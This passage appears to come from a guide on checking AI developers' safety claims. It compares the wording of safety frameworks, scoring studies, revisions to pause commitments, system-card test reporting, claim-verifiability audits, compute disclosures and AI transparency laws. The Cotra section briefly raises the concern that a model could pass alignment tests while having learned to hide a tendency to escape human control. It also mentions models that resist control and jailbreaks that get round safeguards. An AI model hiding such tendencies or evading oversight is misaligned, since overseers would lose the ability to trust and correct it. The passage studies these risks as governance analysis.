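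OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards in light of what other developers have released, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. xAI's exception is broader. It argues that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", which leaves xAI free to release a model despite a bad result.

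### What the verbs promise

You can quickly test any sentence in a framework by asking what the company could do that would violate it. This applies the claim ledger's falsifier column to promises.

| Wording | Company | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "will commission a third-party review", about once a year | Anthropic | Letting much more than a year pass without one |
| "halt further development" at the Critical level | OpenAI | Carrying on without adequate safeguards, though OpenAI judges what is adequate |
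| "aiming" to inform governments of a serious danger | Google DeepMind | Making no attempt to inform them |
| "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | xAI | Nothing |

xAI says it "may" shut down its own system, which any company can already do. A company that says it will "aim to" do something promises only an effort, and outsiders can rarely see how hard it tried. "Will" is much stronger, but the rest of the sentence can limit the commitment. Anthropic's yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer checks whether the company followed its own steps, not whether its models are safe.

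Conditions on rivals' conduct are easier to miss, partly because a definition can contain them. In the Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, a model crossed the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies built equally dangerous models, the first one released might cross the threshold while the second would not, because it would no longer be unique.

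Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, put the condition in a separate clause. If a rival had developed similar capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

OpenAI's exception is the easiest of these to monitor from outside, because OpenAI has to announce that it is using it. When a condition is instead part of a threshold's definition, a model that doesn't meet the condition never reaches the threshold, so the company has nothing to announce.

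### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, turned this kind of reading into a scoring system. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings. They scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% meant no mention and 100% meant exemplary treatment. They gave lower scores for "we may consider" than for "we will". They weighted each criterion by their own view of its importance, and gave the four headings equal weight. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. They published 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and reasons.

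| Company | Overall | Strongest heading | Weakest heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance, 49% | Analysing risks, 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treating risks, 38% | Analysing risks, 28% |
| G42 | 24% | Governance, 38% | Identifying risks, 17% |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks, 27% | Governance, 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treating risks, 27% | Governance, 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treating risks, 28% | Identifying risks, 7% |
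| Amazon | 18% | Treating risks, 23% | Identifying risks, 11% |
| xAI | 16% | Identifying risks, 22% | Treating risks, 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance, 23% | Analysing risks, 11% |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks, 14% | Treating risks, 8% |
| Naver | 10% | Governance, 18% | Identifying and analysing risks, 7% each |
| Cohere | 8% | Treating risks, 12% | Analysing risks, 5% |

These percentages look worse than they are, because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice and the researchers call it aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it does a third of what safety requires. The more informative figure is 54%, the score of a hypothetical framework that copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. Companies could therefore promise much more by adopting provisions that others already have, although a provision that suits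 one company may not suit another.

The order at the top is also fragile. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, entirely because of governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If you average only the other three headings, OpenAI leads by about 33% to 29%. The researchers agreed on the scores through discussion, so differences of a point or two mean little. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check their reasons for each of G42's marks.

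The study's main limit is that it covers documents, not conduct. A company will score well if it publishes good promises and ignores them, and badly if its habits are careful but its framework is thin. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document much like a system card) even though its framework promised to share test results. They also did not judge quality, so a danger threshold set too high to catch anything could earn the same mark as a sensible one.

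Some of the individual scores are more useful than the totals. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and none scored above 50% on committing to halt development when safeguards fall short.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

It is harder to study whether companies keep their promises. The most systematic attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examines an older set of promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting the weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The paper breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators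 and scores all 16 companies on each.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The commitment with the lowest average was the security of model weights, at 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, so the scores don't reflect later changes.

The 53% is based on a scoring rule that gave a company 1 if the researchers found enough evidence in its own published material, and 0 otherwise. A company that broke a promise would therefore get the same score as one that kept it without publishing evidence. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the promises were public and high-profile, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They concede that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything.

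The choice is easier to justify for some indicators than for others. Seven of the 30 fall under the commitment on public reporting, so silence on those is itself a failure. Silence is also good evidence of failure on the two indicators about rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because a reward can't attract reports unless outsiders know about it.

Silence proves much less about security, because a company has good reason not to describe how it watches for thieves among its own staff. Palantir and Salesforce are among the 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights, but Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that this commitment suits companies that largely do not develop models. The first round of promises also applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company that built no such model arguably had no obligations under them.

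I would have preferred a third value, "unknown", as in the claim ledger. Wang and colleagues chose two because simpler scoring leaves less room for subjective judgement, and they point out that others can use their evidence to score differently. The 53% is the share of indicators for which a typical company had published adequate evidence. The true rate of compliance could be higher, because companies may comply without publishing evidence, or lower, because the published accounts may be wrong.

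Stelling and colleagues also gave a zero when a framework left something out, but their reason was better. A framework exists to state a company's promises, so if a promise is missing, the company has not made it there.

### Comparing two versions

Companies revise these documents often, and a promise may disappear between one version and the next, so it helps to compare versions after checking that you have the right document. Anthropic lists the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on a web page with their effective dates, and provides redlines (copies with the changes marked) for the recent ones. The page was last updated on 2 December 2026, but the policy in force that day was version 3.4, effective since 8 July. Citing "Anthropic's policy of December 2026" would mistake the page's date for the policy's.

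Anthropic responds to new laws in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses "catastrophic risk" differently from the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the compliance framework, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. The Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. Cyberattacks are covered in the compliance framework but are not among the Responsible Scaling Policy's risk categories, so whether "Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks" is true depends on which document the writer means.

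Once a reader has the right versions, they can start by comparing the tables of contents. An earlier 2.x version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Version 3.0 (2026) doesn't have that heading, but it has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which is still in version 3.4 (2026). Headings help a reader find which sections to check, but they aren't evidence of what the clauses in those sections say.

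The next step is to put the clauses on the same subject side by side and check whether the company has changed the threshold, the response, the decision-maker or the verb. Stelling and colleagues did this for two companies that revised their frameworks during the study.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | The safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
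| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold for speeding up AI research: for example, double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils oversee the framework | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "may notify" |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside teams test the safeguards | Outside teams may receive unredacted publications |

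Every change in the table makes the promise harder to break. The companies may have had good reasons, such as finding that a number was badly chosen, and their internal practice may not have changed. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were applying what they had learned or backing away from their commitments.

Small changes in vocabulary can matter as much as verbs. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 commentary on an earlier revision, noted that Anthropic had replaced "containment" with "security". Containment had included preventing a model from copying itself out of the company's computers, whereas security meant only preventing theft. The commentary also quotes Anthropic's promise to record differences between versions in a change log. Such a log is helpful, but the redline is worth reading too because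 the company decides which changes the log lists.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a better record than most. It archives each former goal with its original wording, target date and outcome, so anyone can compare the goal with the result. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards that would match everyone in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic declared it complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the completion note opens with a comparison for biological weapons only, so the next thing to check is whether the goal was also met for chemical weapons. Anthropic also designed the test and judged the result itself.

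### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what rivals were doing.

Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, it now commits only to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". An outsider who knew the state of Anthropic's safeguards could have said whether a pause was due under the old wording, but the answer now also depends on what Anthropic believes about its competitors.

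The break in version 3.0 was less sudden than it looks, since version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them. Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some cases, submit it to outside reviewers. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. A reader who describes 3.0 simply as a weakening leaves out these new duties, though none of them replaces a promise to stop.

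The new structure also makes misquotation easier. Anthropic now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are more demanding, so quoting a recommendation as Anthropic's promise overstates what it has committed to. For instance, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the simpler chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections.

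Anthropic explained its reasons, which Stelling and colleagues present as an example for other companies. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a short news item, quotes Anthropic's admission that the danger thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. On pausing, Anthropic mainly argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, so strong measures taken by one company regardless of what the others do could be counterproductive.

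That argument has some force, because if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, less careful ones end up in front. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. It is also a better explanation of why Anthropic might not want to pause alone than of why the company should judge its own lead.

### How the AI Safety Index reaches its grades

The claim that other companies have weakened their promises to pause comes mostly from the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing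 the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic's C+ was the highest, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

The evidence is public, but individual experts' grades are confidential, so outsiders can't rework the averages as they can with Stelling and colleagues' scores. The institute also says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For safety frameworks, it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Both assessments rank Anthropic first, but they rely partly on the same material.

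The two standards differ a great deal, however. Anthropic's framework scored 34% on one and a B- on the other, though for different versions. The experts graded version 3.2, which was already out of date because version 3.3 had taken effect on 26 May, eight days before the evidence cutoff. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further revisions to the policy since the previous risk report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

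The index also contains mistakes. It gives OpenAI a C in the main table and a C+ in the text for the same score of 2.28. The table's grades make sense if the institute rounds down, in which case C is correct. With ordinary rounding, Anthropic's 2.66 would have been a B- and xAI would not have failed, so the scores are more informative than the letter grades.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That may be fair for some indicators, but it hardly excuses Mistral's lack of a safety framework, which it had agreed to publish.

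### Weakened promises to pause at other companies

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the panel as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The index's summary attributes that judgement to "reviewers", but the detailed findings attribute it to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic alone. The points about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the detailed findings also come from a single reviewer. The judgement may well be right, but it is not the considered verdict of seven experts, and readers can test it by reading the frameworks.

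The criticism of OpenAI concerns its exception for rivals' conduct, and the policy's wording supports it. For Google DeepMind, the reviewer wrote that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Stelling and colleagues had already found that version 3.0, unlike version 2.0, allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors. In the same period, Google DeepMind extended the framework to manipulation and to models that resist human control, though it promised less about each danger it covered.

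Meta's case is less clear. Its earlier framework clearly promised to stop development if safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under its April 2026 framework, a model can also reach the Critical level if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, which is a lower threshold. The reviewer's complaint must therefore concern what Meta does once a model reaches that level, but the index's findings do not quote the clauses needed to check this.

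These three companies have explained themselves less fully than Anthropic. The nearest thing to a shared defence comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four belong. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Forum argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. This is true, but it is a commercial reason. To make a safety argument, the Forum would have to show that the disadvantage makes the world more dangerous, as Anthropic at least tried to do.

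By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support. But as the Future of Life Institute notes, their proposals required several companies in several countries to stop together on verifiable terms, and none offered to stop before the others.

In November, Anthropic on its own paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A company can evidently pause without having promised to. The source for this pause is Amodei's essay, not the July policy, so Anthropic can end the pause without breaking or amending any clause. That may change soon, because the company plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic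 Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

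## Can the results in system cards and white papers be checked from what is published?

The promises in a safety framework depend on the test results in system cards. A typical entry gives a score and a few sentences about what it means. To check the score, an outsider would have to repeat the test or see the original records, which developers rarely release. The card therefore has to describe the test fully enough for someone else to repeat it, or at least to judge how much weight to give the score.

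### What a reader needs to know about a test

In the earlier example, a model fails to break into a simulated company network in twenty attempts. A reader needs seven details to judge that result.

| Detail | What to look for | The risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, and whether its safeguards were on | A model that refuses a task looks like one that can't do it |
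| Task set | The number and type of tasks, with an example | The tasks may have little to do with the danger |
| Prompts and tools | The instructions, software and time the model had | Weak elicitation hides what the model can do |
| Number of attempts | Runs per task, and how much the results varied | Luck may explain the score |
| Scoring rule | What counted as success, and who or what graded it | Near-successes may count as failures |
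| Comparison group | How people or other models did on the same tasks | Nobody can tell whether the score is high |
| Decision threshold | The score that would have changed the developer's decision | The developer can call any score reassuring |

The number of attempts determines how low a success rate a test can rule out. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail twenty in a row in about one test out of twenty. An attacker using that model could expect to succeed after about seven tries. It would take 200 straight failures to rule out a success rate above 1.5% with the same confidence.

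McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn against reporting results only for models with safeguards already applied. Such a model may look harmless until somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. They also describe how OpenAI tested its o3 model on a modified version of ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. OpenAI made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. The modified test may well be better, but its scores aren't comparable with those on the original, and outsiders can't repeat it unless OpenAI documents the changes.

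The Frontier Model Forum describes a design in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and others, the comparison group, without it. The important result is the difference between the two groups. If 40% of the novices with the model succeed, the model may have helped them a great deal or not at all, depending on how many succeed without it.

Even a test that anyone can repeat may not support the developer's conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. If a model fails twenty times against one simulated network, that is evidence about networks like that one. Repeating the test and getting the same number would not confirm a system card's conclusion that the model "poses little cyber risk".

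### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

STREAM sets out what a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has about two dozen questions under six headings: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, baseline performance, and interpretation.

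Some of the questions go well beyond the seven details above. If an AI model graded the answers, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether the developer compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders. They ask what findings would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer wrote these down beforehand. They also ask whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant, and how long staff had to interpret them before release, because developers often test on tight commercial schedules.

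STREAM covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could do well by answering every question about a poor test, just as a company can earn a good score for a framework it ignores. But full answers would make the test's weaknesses easier to see.

The first version covers only chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to extend easily to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A result Anthropic published in 2026 is a suitable test. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into a single index to watch for signs that progress is speeding up. It reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 points above the trend of its earlier leading models, which was within the margin of error, and that Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above. The trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was roughly four weeks ahead of it and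 Mythos Preview about five months.

The result does well on several STREAM items. Anthropic named the model, compared it with a stated baseline of eight earlier data points, and accounted for uncertainty, though eight points are few for fitting a line.

Test construction is more of a problem. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic combines public and internal benchmarks using item response theory. This statistical technique estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. An outsider could repeat the calculation with only the public benchmarks, but would probably get a somewhat different line.

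STREAM asks what result would "rule in" a danger. Anthropic's measure of whether progress had sped up could hardly have raised an alarm about Opus 4.7 unless the model had beaten Mythos Preview, because Anthropic compared slopes using only models that advanced the frontier. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not enter directly into the comparison.

A reader may also accept a developer's decision but distrust the process behind it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on an earlier card, endorses the release of that model but warns that Anthropic's process is "breaking down" and may not give the right answer for a later, stronger model.

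### How many published claims can outsiders verify?

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, used a six-field rubric to assess 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It found that an outsider could validate 21% of the claims, or about 13, using only the information released with each one.

The most common causes of failure were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to run the evaluation. Developers could fix the wording with almost no effort. Describing the procedure fully takes more work, but a standard like STREAM would help. Access is the hardest to provide because it may require a private model or confidential test questions. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address all of these failures.

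Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, which fits its small size. It covers about five claims per developer, too few to rank the developers. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The documents cover performance and reliability as well as safety, so the 21% figure is not for safety claims alone. The other 79% are not necessarily false, and an outsider may be able to check some of them by other means, such as retesting a public model.

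A larger audit found a higher share of claims to be "well supported", which is a different standard from "directly verifiable". In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many models. About 38% were well supported, 20% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Among safety claims, 26% were well supported and 28% were unsubstantiated. Anyone can publish a model card on Hugging Face, so these figures may not reflect the leading developers' practice. Still, most claims in both audits fell short of the standard used, and Mahule's comparison suggests that safety claims are harder to verify than others.

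Such percentages depend a good deal on the coding rules. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a rubric for auditing safety papers with unusually explicit rules. Coders may use only the paper, its supplements and the links in it. A promise that data are "available on request" doesn't count unless the paper specifies how to get them, and ambiguous cases receive the lower score. These rules limit coders to what an ordinary reader can see, which is right for judging whether a claim can be checked. They are less suitable for judging the research itself, because a careful study with poor documentation would get a low score.

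### Reading a white paper

White papers pose a different problem because they often describe what companies do in general without reporting what any one company did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is an example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All six develop AI models, so they have an interest in how outsiders assess them.

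The Forum gives three purposes for outside assessment. Assessors may confirm the developer's own tests, for instance by repeating them. They may test the developer's claims with methods they choose themselves. Or they may add expertise and staff that the developer lacks, which does less to check its claims.

The Forum says the report mainly covers approaches "used or considered" by various members, and "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards". A company that considered letting outsiders repeat its tests but decided against it would fit that description, so a reader can't cite the report as evidence that any particular member allows this.

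| What the Forum writes | Type of statement | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors "might re-run entire evaluation suites" when risks are high | Possibility | The Forum considers this reasonable |
| Replication "often reveals subtle but important issues" | Description, with no named case | The Forum reports this experience |
| Replication benefits from qualified assessors and appropriate access | Recommendation | The Forum favours this, but doesn't bind its members to it |
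| Few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments | Claim about the field | A lead to check elsewhere |

The Frontier Model Forum writes that repeating a test may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, "from exact prompts to scoring rubrics", and that this is often difficult to achieve. The admission is believable because it reflects poorly on the Forum's members, but they write the documentation themselves and so could remove part of the difficulty.

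The Forum also mentions cost, confidential techniques and the randomness of models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Randomness is a reason to publish the number of runs and the spread of results, but repeating the test is still worthwhile. Outsiders can sometimes find a flaw without running a test. The Forum suggests that reviewers ask whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model hacks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, test real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving.

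### The training compute of Claude models

A precise claim can still be impossible to check. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's pretraining loss curve, a measure of how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. Kaplan also claimed that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was below 10<sup>26</sup> for most Claude models released in 2026, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported.

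The claim changed in retelling within a day. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote that Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part" used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim was about "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had pushed the frontier. Because small models count towards that "most" as much as large ones, the most powerful models may have used more, and Nesov thinks they probably did.

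To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which models it covers, the total for each, and what each total includes. For example, a developer that continues training an existing model could count the earlier operations or leave them out. A clarification on Twitter, which backslashN links to, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, but someone who read only the article would not see that clarification.

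Outsiders have tried to estimate the totals for themselves. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where the active parameters are those the model uses at any one time, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and about 120 training tokens for each, which comes to roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. After Kaplan's article Nesov revised the guesses to about 450 billion and 60, giving roughly 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The new estimate fits the claim, but only because Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit it, so it doesn't confirm the claim. Anthropic publishes neither number.

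People are already drawing policy conclusions from the claim. Some proposed international agreements would control AI by monitoring the largest computing clusters. backslashN saw the figure as bad news for these proposals because it suggests that smaller, unmonitored clusters could train capable models. Nesov was less pessimistic, arguing that the most dangerous capabilities may still need more compute than this.

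The loss curve is valuable evidence of a kind companies rarely share, but outsiders can't check it either, because they have neither the raw models nor the text Anthropic tested them on. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the curve's shape can be compared with that of the curve OpenAI published in November, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

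An audit could make claims about compute checkable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between uses such as research and serving customers, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. These disclosures would not give the total compute used for any one model, though the auditor might see records that do. Anthropic has released a snapshot of its own compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to have embedded outsiders monitor such figures.

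### Should publishing evidence come before verification?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of verifying companies' safety claims is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, discusses loss-of-control risk, the danger that people lose the ability to restrain AI systems, and argues that companies' claims about it are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove cleanly. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may have learned to do so in training. No company's public claims cover all the important questions.

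Cotra concludes that companies and outside investigators should first produce and publish much more concrete evidence. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, and share as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could interpret the evidence for themselves.

Cotra expects this to help in three ways. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which competitors would find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. And the public could tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies that give them access.

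Kaplan's claim about compute doesn't fit this diagnosis very well, because its wording is precise enough to test and outsiders mainly lack access to the records. Claims that a company delayed a training run or carried out a promised test are similar, and the kind of auditor Brundage and colleagues propose could start checking those now. Cotra's argument is much stronger for judgements of risk, because an auditor who reads every file still can't verify that a risk is "very low" until people agree on how to measure it. Cotra also regards auditing as valuable, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do first.

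Publishing more information may not improve anyone's understanding. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines rules on disclosing training data and identifies three common gaps: the required disclosures may not serve the stated goal, the rules may go unenforced, and the information may not change developers' behaviour or public understanding. Cotra's proposal could run into the same problems, especially if companies choose which evidence to publish.

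METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how far an evaluator can currently go in making its results checkable. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as its authors can. But METR described its methods without publishing its prompts or code, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis that produced the figure of 700 agents.

### Reasons for withholding details

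Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) list trade secrets, privacy and security as the usual justifications for limiting outsiders' access. They add that limited access makes it easier for companies to misrepresent their systems.

The security argument is strongest for biological and chemical tests. Publishing a detailed question about making a pathogen, along with the correct answer, could help someone make it. Even revealing which tasks a model is good at may draw attention to those tasks. A full account of how a safeguard detects misuse could also show attackers how to avoid detection.

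Protecting trade secrets is also a partly valid reason to withhold results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the company's loss measurements gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki published them anyway because he believed that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Other companies could weigh this differently. But commercial secrecy can also hide danger. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

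These arguments may justify withholding test questions, exact prompts and some details of the tools. A developer needs a better reason than security to leave out the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, how well the graders agreed, or what score would have stopped a release, because it is much harder to see how an attacker or competitor would benefit from knowing these.

If details really are hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the system card. Readers still wouldn't see the questions, but they would know who had seen them. The statement's usefulness depends on how independent the third party is and what the developer allows it to publish.

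## How do you establish what a law or code requires?

Three American states and the European Union now require AI developers to make some disclosures that used to be voluntary. Claims about safety practices therefore often take the form "the law requires it" or "the company broke the law". The first kind can be checked against the official text of the statute, which is complete proof of the duties it creates. Many mistakes about those duties come from the statute's definitions, starting dates and earlier drafts.

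The state laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (better known as SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's wording. The EU's AI Act is far broader, but one chapter covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

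### The order of checks

1. Official text. Look on the legislature's own site or in the official code. News stories and law firms' summaries are useful mainly for finding the right section.
2. Status. A proposal binds nobody. A law may be signed but not yet in force, or in force before anyone can enforce it.
3. Definitions and thresholds. These determine which companies, models and events the law covers.
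4. Operative clause. Find the sentence that imposes the duty, usually with the word "shall", and read its exceptions.
5. Later amendments. Check that no newer law has changed that sentence.
6. Enforcement. Find out who can act on a breach and what the penalty is.

A claim that fails an early check, for instance because the bill never passed, needs no further work.

### Has it become law, and in what wording?

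You can quote an official text of New York's RAISE Act accurately and still misstate the law. An early version on the New York State Senate website defined frontier models partly by whether the computing used to train them cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to amend it, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals and replaces the earlier article and drops the cost test.

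The new version is not in force yet either. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* already appears in copies of the state code, but ends with a note that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2026, it is therefore correct to write that New York "will require" something of developers, not that it "requires" it.

Bills can look like laws, too. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would make large developers hire an outside verifier every year, and it contains the words "do enact as follows", as every New York bill does. Only its heading shows that a senator introduced it on 15 May and that it was on its way to a committee. The RAISE Act has no such requirement because negotiators dropped third-party audits from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York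 bills also print old and new law together, and a careless reader may quote words in square brackets, which are old law that the bill would delete.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators had weakened the bill before it passed. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to one analysis for the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly.

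The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives an outdated penalty of up to $10 million for repeated violations. The enacted maximum is $1 million per violation, as set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The Centre may have worked from an earlier draft.

### Which words create a duty?

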